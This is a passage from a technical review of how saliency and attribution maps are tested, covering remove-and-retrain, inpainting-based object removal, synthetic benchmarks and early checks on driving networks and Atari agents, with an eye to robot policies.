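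Retraining makes a large difference. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network failed largely because the images looked strange. They also built a toy problem with 16 inputs, only four of which mattered, and tested the worst possible ranking of them. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed flat until the 12 useless inputs were gone and useful ones began to be removed. On real photographs, plain gradients and two other common methods did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, while two methods that average over many noisy copies of the image did much better.

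Retraining on modified data takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three repeats, which required 120 training runs, so it used a dataset of tiny images instead of ImageNet. Retraining a policy the size of OpenVLA even once would be a major undertaking.

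A deeper difficulty is that the retrained network is not the one the map describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. That seems fair when a classifier's results are averaged over thousands of images, but it is less reassuring for a single policy. A policy retrained without the mug might learn to navigate by the poster. Its success would show that the poster contains enough information for the task, but not that the original policy used it.

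Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but dispute the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that if a fixed model's output changes when part of its input is replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

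Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any training example, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights and the developer's choice of settings. They imagine a model that learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a test that replaces the word with a blank token absent from training. Every importance score then depends on the model's response to that token. Similarly, two policies trained on identical demonstrations from different seeds might treat mugs alike but respond differently to a grey square in the mug's place, so the test would give the mug a different importance for each policy.

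They propose showing the model damaged inputs during its original training. They doubled each batch by adding copies with between half and 95% of the words removed at random, and test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. Hesse and colleagues did much the same for image classifiers, training them on images with missing patches. This takes one training run instead of hundreds, and the model tested is the one the map explains. But it has to be done before the policy is finished, because fine-tuning a downloaded policy on grey squares again means studying a different policy.

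### What the outline gives away

Even a fill that the network has learned to ignore can leak information through its shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so the test paints over the object, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the paint. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the test scores the map poorly.

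They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels, $x'$ the image after filling, and $I$ mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the filled image, as it can with any fixed colour. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on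 the full images.

They therefore looked for a fill that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. This made the scores far more consistent. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are deleted first, but the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining. With the new fill, it rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference with the new fill, as the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one deletion order and 0.94 for the other. They therefore dropped retraining and called the result ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

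ROAD is still biased toward blurry attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The scores improved because a blurred map deletes pixels in clumps, which destroy more of a picture than scattered dots do. On photographs of birds, a network retrained with half of each image removed as random dots scored 71%, while one retrained with half removed as a single random rectangle scored 28%.

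Removing whole objects avoids this last problem, because the scene sets the outlines and every map is tested on the same removals. But the outline still leaks information about the object. A grey patch in the exact shape of a mug is good evidence that a mug is there, and a policy may well steer around it. Averaging the neighbouring pixels hides scattered dots but would turn a mug-sized hole into a smooth smear, so hiding a whole object requires a better inpainting method.

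### Painting in the background

Inpainting models fill a masked region with plausible background, but they sometimes put something else there. *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024) describes attempts to reveal an album behind a teddy bear with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the mask covered only the hidden part of the album, the generator could extend the bear into it. When the mask covered the whole bear, the generator could produce a new, unexpected object. In a removal test, this would mean that the mug had been replaced rather than removed.

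Traces that an object leaves outside its outline are even harder to remove. In *GeoRemover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) show that a tool trained to change only the masked pixels erases a child but leaves the child's shadow on the ground. A tool that could also edit other pixels erased the shadow, but also erased an adult standing nearby. They instead delete the object from an estimated depth map, which contains no shadows, and then generate a new photograph to match the edited depth.

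These traces matter because a model can use them. Manalu and colleagues describe a car that has been removed from a scene while the red glare of its tail-lights remains. If the driving model still brakes, removing the car seems to have no effect and the car appears not to matter, though the model may be responding sensibly to the glow of a car ahead. Leftover traces therefore tend to make an object look less important than it is, while a conspicuous patch tends to make it look more important. One edit can introduce both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

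To choose a tool, Manalu and colleagues had five annotators rate edited driving footage on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators first judged the edited frame alone, then compared it with the original.

| Question | ObjectClear | RORem | DiffuEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the frame look real? | 4.45 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| Is the object gone and the background restored? | 4.64 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 4.67 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
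| Is the rest of the frame intact? | 4.70 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Average | 4.61 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

ObjectClear can edit beyond the mask, which probably explains why it handles shadows and glare best. Manalu and colleagues still corrected the automatic masks by hand, inspected the edits and discarded any with telltale traces. They then gave the rest to three driving models. The inspection makes the remaining edits more trustworthy, but it may also bias the sample towards scenes that are easy to edit and away from harder ones, such as wet roads at night.

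The annotators never saw the real road without the car, so their ratings measure how convincing the edits are. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) compares edits with reference videos that don't contain the object. It uses 180 pairs of videos, each with one version that includes an object and one that doesn't. For half of the pairs, the researchers filmed a scene from a tripod, removed the object and filmed again. For the other half, the video generator Veo 3 produced an empty scene and then added the object, so the reference for those shadows is also generated. The masks cover only the object, and 127 of the videos contain a shadow, 61 a reflection, and 37 a physical trace such as ripples, footprints or things the object has pushed aside.

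A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1, compares each edit with the true empty scene and separately scores how well the object and its traces were removed, from 1 to 5. Its trace scores correlate with people's at 0.73, compared with 0.79 between people. EffectErase, the best of the ten video tools in the main comparison, scored 4.02 on the object but only 3.16 on its traces. Because a faint shadow covers few pixels, DiffuEraser could come closest to the true scene pixel by pixel and still score only 2.63 on traces. Traces of steam and of physical disturbance were the hardest to remove.

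Ekin and colleagues also ran ObjectClear on single frames. It scored about 3.0 on traces, far below the 4.67 from the annotators of the driving footage. Part of the gap must come from the material, because nearly every BeyondMasks scene contains a difficult trace and many driving scenes don't. The judges and instructions also differed. But some of the gap may arise because a person who sees a clean-looking road can't tell that the light on it is wrong, an error that might still affect a driving model.

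Repeating the experiment with a second editing tool helps guard against artifacts of the first. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from 307 photographs and measured how much each removal changed a one-sentence description of the scene, for people and for 19 vision-language models. The models depended more on an object's size than people did. The editing tool could have caused this, because removing a larger object leaves a larger area for the tool to fill in. They redid all 1,306 edits with MAT, an older inpainting model that works on a different principle, and the difference remained.

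They also checked for changes outside the masks. In one scene, removing a television had also removed the pink glow of its lighting from the wall. Such changes were only slightly greater for larger objects, and all but one of the models responded to them about as strongly as people did. This is good evidence for a conclusion about averages, but weaker evidence about any single photograph. Testing a saliency map for one scene requires that the removal effects in that scene persist when a different tool is used to remove the object.

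Another option is to replace the object instead of erasing it. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, then copies regions of the original back in until the classifier predicts the original class again, so no region is left blank. For the robot, swapping the mug for a can would keep an obstacle in place and test whether it matters that the obstacle is a mug.

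### Leaving it out of the world

Ekin and colleagues write a video frame as $V_t = R(S_t, O)$, where $S_t$ is the physical state of the scene, $O$ is the object and $R$ is the process that turns them into pixels. They define a correct removal as one that produces $R(S_t, \varnothing)$, the same scene rendered without the object. A simulator can compute this image, which inpainting has to estimate.

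In a simulator, the experimenter can delete the mug and render the scene again. The simulator tracks which pixels belong to the mug, so nobody has to draw or correct a mask. The renderer recalculates the lighting, so the mug's shadow disappears too. The experimenter can also reload the same starting state, with or without the mug, as often as needed. Deleting the mug from a saved state is safer than deleting it from the scene file. If the simulator places objects at random one after another, removing one from the file can change where the others go. The experimenter can also use re-rendered images to measure the error in other methods. If the policy is given an inpainted image and a re-rendered one, the difference between its two actions is the error due to the edit, measured in millimetres like the removal effect.

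Removing an object causes problems when it supports another object. If a bowl stands on a box and the experimenter deletes the box, the bowl drops to the table once the simulation continues, and the policy faces two changes instead of one. If the experimenter removes the box from the image but leaves it in the physics simulation, the bowl appears to float, which no demonstration will have shown, and the arm may hit the invisible box. The best objects to remove are those that touch nothing except the table.

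Simulated images are also less varied than real ones. Ekin and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark of rendered pairs for this, since it mostly isolates single lighting effects. For a policy trained on real camera images, the whole simulated kitchen may be out of distribution, with or without the mug. Fine-tuning the policy in the simulator helps, but the results then apply to the fine-tuned version. Even perfect rendering doesn't remove the distribution shift entirely. If the mug was on the table in every demonstration of a task, a flawless image of the table without it is still new to the policy, and a change in behaviour could be a response to that novelty.

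Lifting the mug off a real table has the same limitation, but the light, the reflections and the camera noise are automatically right. It works only for scenes that stay still, so it can't be used on recorded traffic. Between the two runs, the daylight can change, the arm can start from a slightly different position, and the person removing the mug can nudge the plate. BeyondMasks keeps such differences small by using a tripod and filming back to back. Researchers working with a robot can also measure them by lifting the mug, putting it back in the same place and running the policy again. Any change from the original run is the noise floor for removal by hand.

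## How do attribution methods score on controlled synthetic images?

Computer-generated images avoid many of these problems because researchers can render them again with one thing missing. Between 2019 and 2024, before VLA policies became common, researchers built several benchmarks for image classifiers on this principle. Some remove part of the image and measure the effect, and others plant a cue.

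### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has the same body and five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They modelled a few versions of each part, which gave 2,592 possible combinations, and picked 50 at random to be the species. Each part attaches directly to the body, so removing one never leaves another floating.

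They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that the classifier would be familiar with incomplete birds. If a bird could belong to several species because a part such as the beak is missing, the training target gives each of those species equal probability.

Explanations come in different forms, such as heat maps and sets of example patches, so the benchmark first converts each one into statements about parts. One conversion gives every part an importance score, which for a heat map is the total attribution on that part's pixels. The other lists the important parts, which for a heat map are those with more than a set share of the total attribution. Hesse and colleagues then compute three scores between 0 and 1.

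Completeness measures whether the list contains the parts the classifier needs. Keeping only the listed parts should leave the answer unchanged, removing them should change it, and the list should include enough parts to identify the species. A list of every part would do well on these three tests, so half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects that hardly affect the output.

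Correctness compares the importance scores with the removal effects. For each of $N$ images, the researchers compute the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between the two, and then rescale the average:

$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all.

Contrastivity measures whether the map changes with the answer it is supposed to explain. The researchers choose two other species that each share two parts with the pictured bird, with no overlap between the pairs. The map for each species' score should put more weight on that species' two shared parts than the map for the other species does.

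Integrated gradients did consistently well. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually a black picture, and averages the gradient over all the blends between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Grad-CAM, another popular method, weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients and combines them into a coarse heat map. The table shows some of the 24 combinations of classifier and method. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

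| Classifier | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
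| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

BagNet probably came first because a map with one number per pixel is a good description of how it works, since it examines small squares of the image separately and adds up the evidence. Grad-CAM was nearly as good on VGG-16 but much worse on the other two networks, which suggests that a method's score on one architecture is a poor guide to its score on another.

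The correctness scores are low. On ResNet-50, every general-purpose method that assigns graded importance scored between 0.53 and 0.59, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.18. The maps often identified the parts that mattered but were poor at ranking them by importance. The test itself may partly explain the low scores. If a bird's wings and its tail each identify the species, removing either may have little effect, as with the two red lights.

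Some of the differences in score are not meaningful. LIME's mean of about 0.3 is an artifact of the scoring, which gave it zero for correctness and contrastivity because the tested version only marks pixels as important or unimportant. Training networks a second time changed the mean scores by up to 0.039, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.85 on VGG-16 is too small to matter.

### Planted cues in trained networks

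The other approach is to control what the network learns. An early example was BAM (Yang and Kim, 2019). Kim and colleagues describe it as combining an object from one photograph with the background of another, so that the experimenter can know which of the two a classifier relies on. CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) also has a known right answer, but uses rendered scenes.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, SMERF, to test whether methods that handle one relevant object can also handle several that interact. It uses the small black images with a letter and two boxes described earlier. They trained networks on seven labelling rules and tested ten saliency methods, some in several variants. Two of the rules are simple, for example "positive if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. Under one of these, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether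 the large box is too. Otherwise, it depends on whether the letter is A or B.

The researchers had checked that each network followed its rule, so they knew which objects an attribution map should highlight in every image. They scored each map by the share of its total attribution that fell on those objects, and counted more than half as a success.

Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients and three related methods did not. Even the methods that passed lost accuracy when irrelevant objects appeared in the picture, because some of the attribution moved onto those objects. Only one method, a variant of DeepLIFT, passed on every group of images under both simple rules. DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference image back through the network.

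The methods did much worse on the complex rules. Of the 75 pairings of a method variant with one of the five rules, 74 failed on at least one group of images. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed. The same decline appeared in two larger networks. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores fell well below the pass mark even for the simple rules.

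### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the images does not determine what a network learns from them. They trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge, and it classified both correctly. It still classified both correctly when shown only the edge shapes, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. A benchmark that expected attribution maps to highlight both shapes would have penalised a map for correctly ignoring the centre.

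Testing every combination of objects, as Kim and colleagues did, would have exposed this, but it would not show whether a network recognises a box by its whole area or just its corners. A more recent benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) has the same limitation. It places small circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the right answer. The background is unrelated to the class, so there is good reason to penalise maps that highlight it, but a network could still identify a triangle from one corner.

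Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network looks at an image with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It starts with small circuits that detect a particular whole number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

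For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. A detector for 5 therefore outputs $1 - 0 = 1$ when the input is 5, and $1 - 1 = 0$ when it is 6. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, combine to recognise a colour $(R, G, B)$:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour. Every pixel of the winning colour supports the answer equally, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and the background has no effect. Each pixel therefore has a known correct attribution, including its sign.

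To imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar inputs, the researchers added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counters through random connections. These channels are inactive on normal images.

The researchers scored each map on how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels and how fully it covered them, and set a pass mark of 0.5 for the combined score. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed when they used black to represent a missing pixel, but passed when they used the true background, a dark grey that looks almost the same. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME passed with one program for dividing the image into regions and failed with another. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only supporting pixels and blurred the right answer to match its coarse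 maps.

These failures show that a method is not reliable on every network of this type. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pass is weaker evidence, because the method might still fail on another network.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can also use a network with a known right answer to check the scores they rely on when they don't have one. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they recovered the planted truth, and then by three common scores. Deletion blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how the output falls. Insertion starts with a black image and adds pixels back. Sensitivity-N blacks out random sets of $N$ pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the change in output.

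The table gives the reported rank correlations between each score's ranking and the true ranking. The last column comes from a simpler network that counts white pixels on a black background, where black is a familiar fill.

| Score | Four colours, erratic on unseen colours | Four colours, without that effect | White on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
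| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In the first column, the insertion ranking is almost unrelated to the true one. Even 0.65 is modest for eight methods, since a random ordering would do as well about one time in twenty. The exact figures are uncertain, because the rankings printed in the paper's appendix give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first column, which would make the scores look even worse. The first two columns also use different definitions of the right answer, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the effect of unseen colours.

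A better insertion or deletion score is therefore not enough to show that one method is more faithful than another, though the evidence is stronger if the fill is familiar to the network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still uses insertion and deletion to measure faithfulness, on the grounds that they avoid the pointing game's assumption that a model uses the image regions people expect. They do, but they introduce another assumption about how the network reacts to damaged images. AttributionLab can't show how often that assumption fails in practice, because its designers chose how erratic the network would be.

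In later work on photographs, Hesse and colleagues tried to remove the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on images with missing patches before running the single-deletion test described earlier. They removed one random patch from half of the fine-tuning images. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, the patch's position carries no information about the class.

Fine-tuning changed the classifier only slightly, which matters because people want explanations of the original. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Repeating the whole procedure with random noise instead of black patches also left the ranking of methods nearly unchanged (rank correlation 0.99), as did using blurred patches (0.96).

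The ranking did change with the type of test. In the next table, higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column. Incremental deletion removes parts of the image in order of importance. The last column shows the correctness score on the rendered birds.

| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network | Rendered birds |
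|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Input × gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM scores best on images unfamiliar to the network, and a form of integrated gradients scores best on familiar ones. The best baseline differs between the third and fourth columns, even though both come from familiar images. The differences in the last column are also very small.

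Duan and colleagues found even less agreement when they varied the classifier and the photographs. They ranked eight methods by deletion in 26 settings and called two rankings strongly correlated if the coefficient exceeded 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons when they changed the classifier and in 5 of 18 when they changed the dataset. Rankings from removing the least important pixels first never correlated strongly with those from removing the most important first. In a smaller trial, the ROAD fill did not solve the problem. Rankings were stable only between stages of the same training run. Input × gradient ranks first on their combined leaderboard but last in every column of the table above.

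The most recent full comparison, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026), argues that the remove-and-retrain test ROAR treats signed maps unfairly. Pixels with strongly negative scores can be evidence for a rival class and still show part of the object. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the strongly negative ones remain, and a retrained network can use them to recognise the object.

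They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead, and retraining only the network's final layer. They also run the reverse test, deleting the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the method's score. On ImageNet photographs, this gave the following results for ResNet-50 and Swin, a type of vision transformer:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin |
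|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Input × gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues offer two possible reasons why integrated gradients collapses on Swin. The output may barely change along most of the path from the baseline, so the average gradient contains little useful information, or the effects of different inputs may cancel. For example, effects cancel for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. The two inputs are equal all along the straight path between these points, so both gradients are zero and both inputs get zero attribution. Yet changing either one alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Smoothing adds noise to the path, which breaks the cancellation.

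This explanation is plausible, but the benefit of smoothing is not settled. In the single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues, also with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, smoothing lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.196 to 0.049. That test removes a single patch, while the other removes up to 90% of the pixels, so they may measure different things. Cai and colleagues also support their test partly by noting that it ranks integrated gradients above simpler methods, as theory predicts, which makes the test weaker as independent evidence that integrated gradients is better.

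### Would the results carry over to a policy?

These results may not carry over to robot policies, which are very different from the hand-set networks. One of these networks has 675,033 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as OpenVLA. Its colour detectors are also unusually sensitive. Changing a pixel's red value by one step out of 255 turns a detector off, whereas such a small change would rarely affect a trained network. A gradient-based method might therefore fail on the hand-set network for reasons that would not arise in a policy. Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test transformers, which most VLA models use.

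The trained networks in the other benchmarks are less artificial, but the evidence on realistic images is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that stadium backgrounds made the maps worse, so they see their results as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts for their birds and found little difference. The scoring methods may explain why the results differ. Any attribution that lands on a stadium lowers a map's score, while the correctness score for the birds only compares one part with another.

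If a method is supposed to work on any network, its failure on a toy problem is informative. Anyone using integrated gradients on a policy has good reason to try several baselines and see whether the map changes. A success transfers less easily, particularly if it involved a single relevant object, because much of what a robot does is conditional. For example, whether the arm should move towards the bowl or the plate depends on whether the gripper is already holding the bowl. That rule is closer to the complex rules on which nearly every method failed than to the simple ones.

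*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies attribution maps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, argues that a method should beat the best trivial map, not just a random one. For a robot arm, a suitable trivial map might always highlight the gripper and whatever is nearest to it. This map would often look right and might predict many removal effects, even though it uses no information about the policy.

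## Did saliency maps pass tests on game agents and early driving networks?

Before most of those classifier benchmarks existed, researchers had begun testing saliency maps on models that act. In 2017, two groups checked maps of networks that steer cars, and a third planted a cue for agents that play Atari games. Researchers can test a map of such a model by changing the scene and watching what the model does, but few did. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found experiments behind only three of 46 published claims that relied on saliency maps of game agents.

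### Steering networks in 2017

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into a network that steers from a windscreen camera. Five convolutional layers turn each frame into a 10-by-20 grid of vectors. An attention weight scales each vector before the network computes the steering command, so the weights are part of the computation. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was about 2.5 degrees with or without attention.

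Kim and Canny tested the bright blobs in the attention map one at a time. They scattered 500 points over the map, more densely where attention was high, grouped the points into clusters and outlined each cluster. Then they set the pixels inside the outline to zero. If the steering prediction got no worse, they deleted that blob from the map. This step, which they call causal filtering, removed 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a second set. They suggest that attention has to pick out every place that might matter, such as a bush where road signs often stand, and that later layers then classify it as just a bush.

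Most bright blobs in this network's saliency maps were therefore misleading. The exact percentages are less certain, because one edge of a lane can compensate when the other is masked, and the black masks can disturb the steering by themselves. The filtered maps have not been tested independently, since the same masking produced them.

A month later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) published a check on PilotNet, a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. They average the feature maps in the deepest of five convolutional layers, enlarge the result to the size of the layer below, multiply it by that layer's averaged map, and repeat until they reach the image. The resulting maps highlight lane markings, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the roadside. But because the calculation leaves out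 the three layers that turn visual features into a steering command, the maps show what activates the visual layers, not whether the steering depends on it.

The researchers tested the map by moving parts of the image instead of removing them. They marked the pixels where the map was brightest, widened the marked regions by 30 pixels, and slid them sideways while the rest of the image stayed still. Then they slid only the rest, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, the median steering command changed in proportion to how far the marked regions moved, and by nearly as much as when the whole image moved. Sliding only the background had a much smaller effect.

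Sliding suits a steering network because the experimenter can predict the direction of the change as well as its presence. Both edits also break the image along the same outline, so the break is unlikely to explain the difference between their effects. Bojarski and colleagues don't compare their map with a simpler one, such as a plain band drawn around the road, or report how much of the image the widened regions covered. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), which calls the method VisualBackProp, treats the test as confirmation that the highlighted regions are relevant. That seems right, but an edge detector might also have passed the test.

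Later work on driving found clearer failures. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) tested a driving model with built-in attention by deleting parts of the scene and redrawing the attention map. In some examples the attention moved to another sensible cue, but in others the map failed to show what had caused the car's behaviour.

### Hint pixels and brake lights

Games made it possible to plant the cue. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, computed maps by blurring one spot of the screen at a time. If $I$ is the frame, $A$ a blurred copy and $M$ a soft mask centred on the spot, the altered frame is

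$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The spot's score is half the squared change in the agent's action scores. The blur makes the agent less certain where, say, the ball is.

They then added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move. One set of agents learned to predict the expert's moves from these frames. Control agents learned from frames whose hint pixels had random values, so they had to look at the game itself. All of the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

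The maps also helped people who were not experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Eleven students picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy after watching the plain videos, and 18 did after seeing the maps. After seeing the maps, 21 students also chose the hint pixels as what the hint-reading agent mainly used.

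This was an early success for a saliency map with a planted cue, but the test was easy because the hints sat alone at the edge of the screen. Another weakness is that the evidence for the agents' reliance on the hints comes from their training and from the maps. Scrambling the hints during play would have settled whether the agents relied on them, as Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar later did for their classifiers by testing them on every combination of objects. In some frames the map also highlighted the ball, and without such a test we can't tell whether the map was wrong or the agent used the ball as a second cue.

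de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, planted a cue that does harm. They introduce it with an imagined car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from recordings of a human driver can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives by itself the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. A second network, trained with the dashboard hidden, has to watch for pedestrians and drives well. People sometimes retell this as a road test, but it is only an illustration.

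De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks, including the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. They printed the expert's previous action on each frame as a small number. Experts often repeat an action, so the number predicts the next action. Policies trained with the number had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, yet they scored worse in play than policies trained without it, or needed far more demonstrations to catch up. In *Pong*, the policy trained with the number had lower error on held-out frames than the policy trained without it. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier driving research, where a simulated car that could see its own past path predicted the recordings better but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

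De Haan and colleagues didn't test saliency maps, but their set-up would suit such a test better than hint pixels, because the drop in play confirms that the policy relies on the cue. The hint pixels stayed accurate during play, so an agent that read them still played well.

Their remedy was to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the game and keep those that earned the most reward. In *Pong* this kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. The result can't replace an attribution map, because it describes what a good policy should use rather than what the confused policy used. The field has not solved the underlying problem either. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases, such as driving policies that stay stopped because they are already stopped and robot policies that tie their actions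 to the camera viewpoint, and notes that each has needed its own fix.

### Forty-six claims

By 2019, researchers were widely using saliency maps to describe what game agents had learned. Atrey and colleagues looked through 90 papers that cited four kinds of saliency map and found 11 that used one as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46 claims in these papers, the researchers treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims and ran no separate experiment for any of them.

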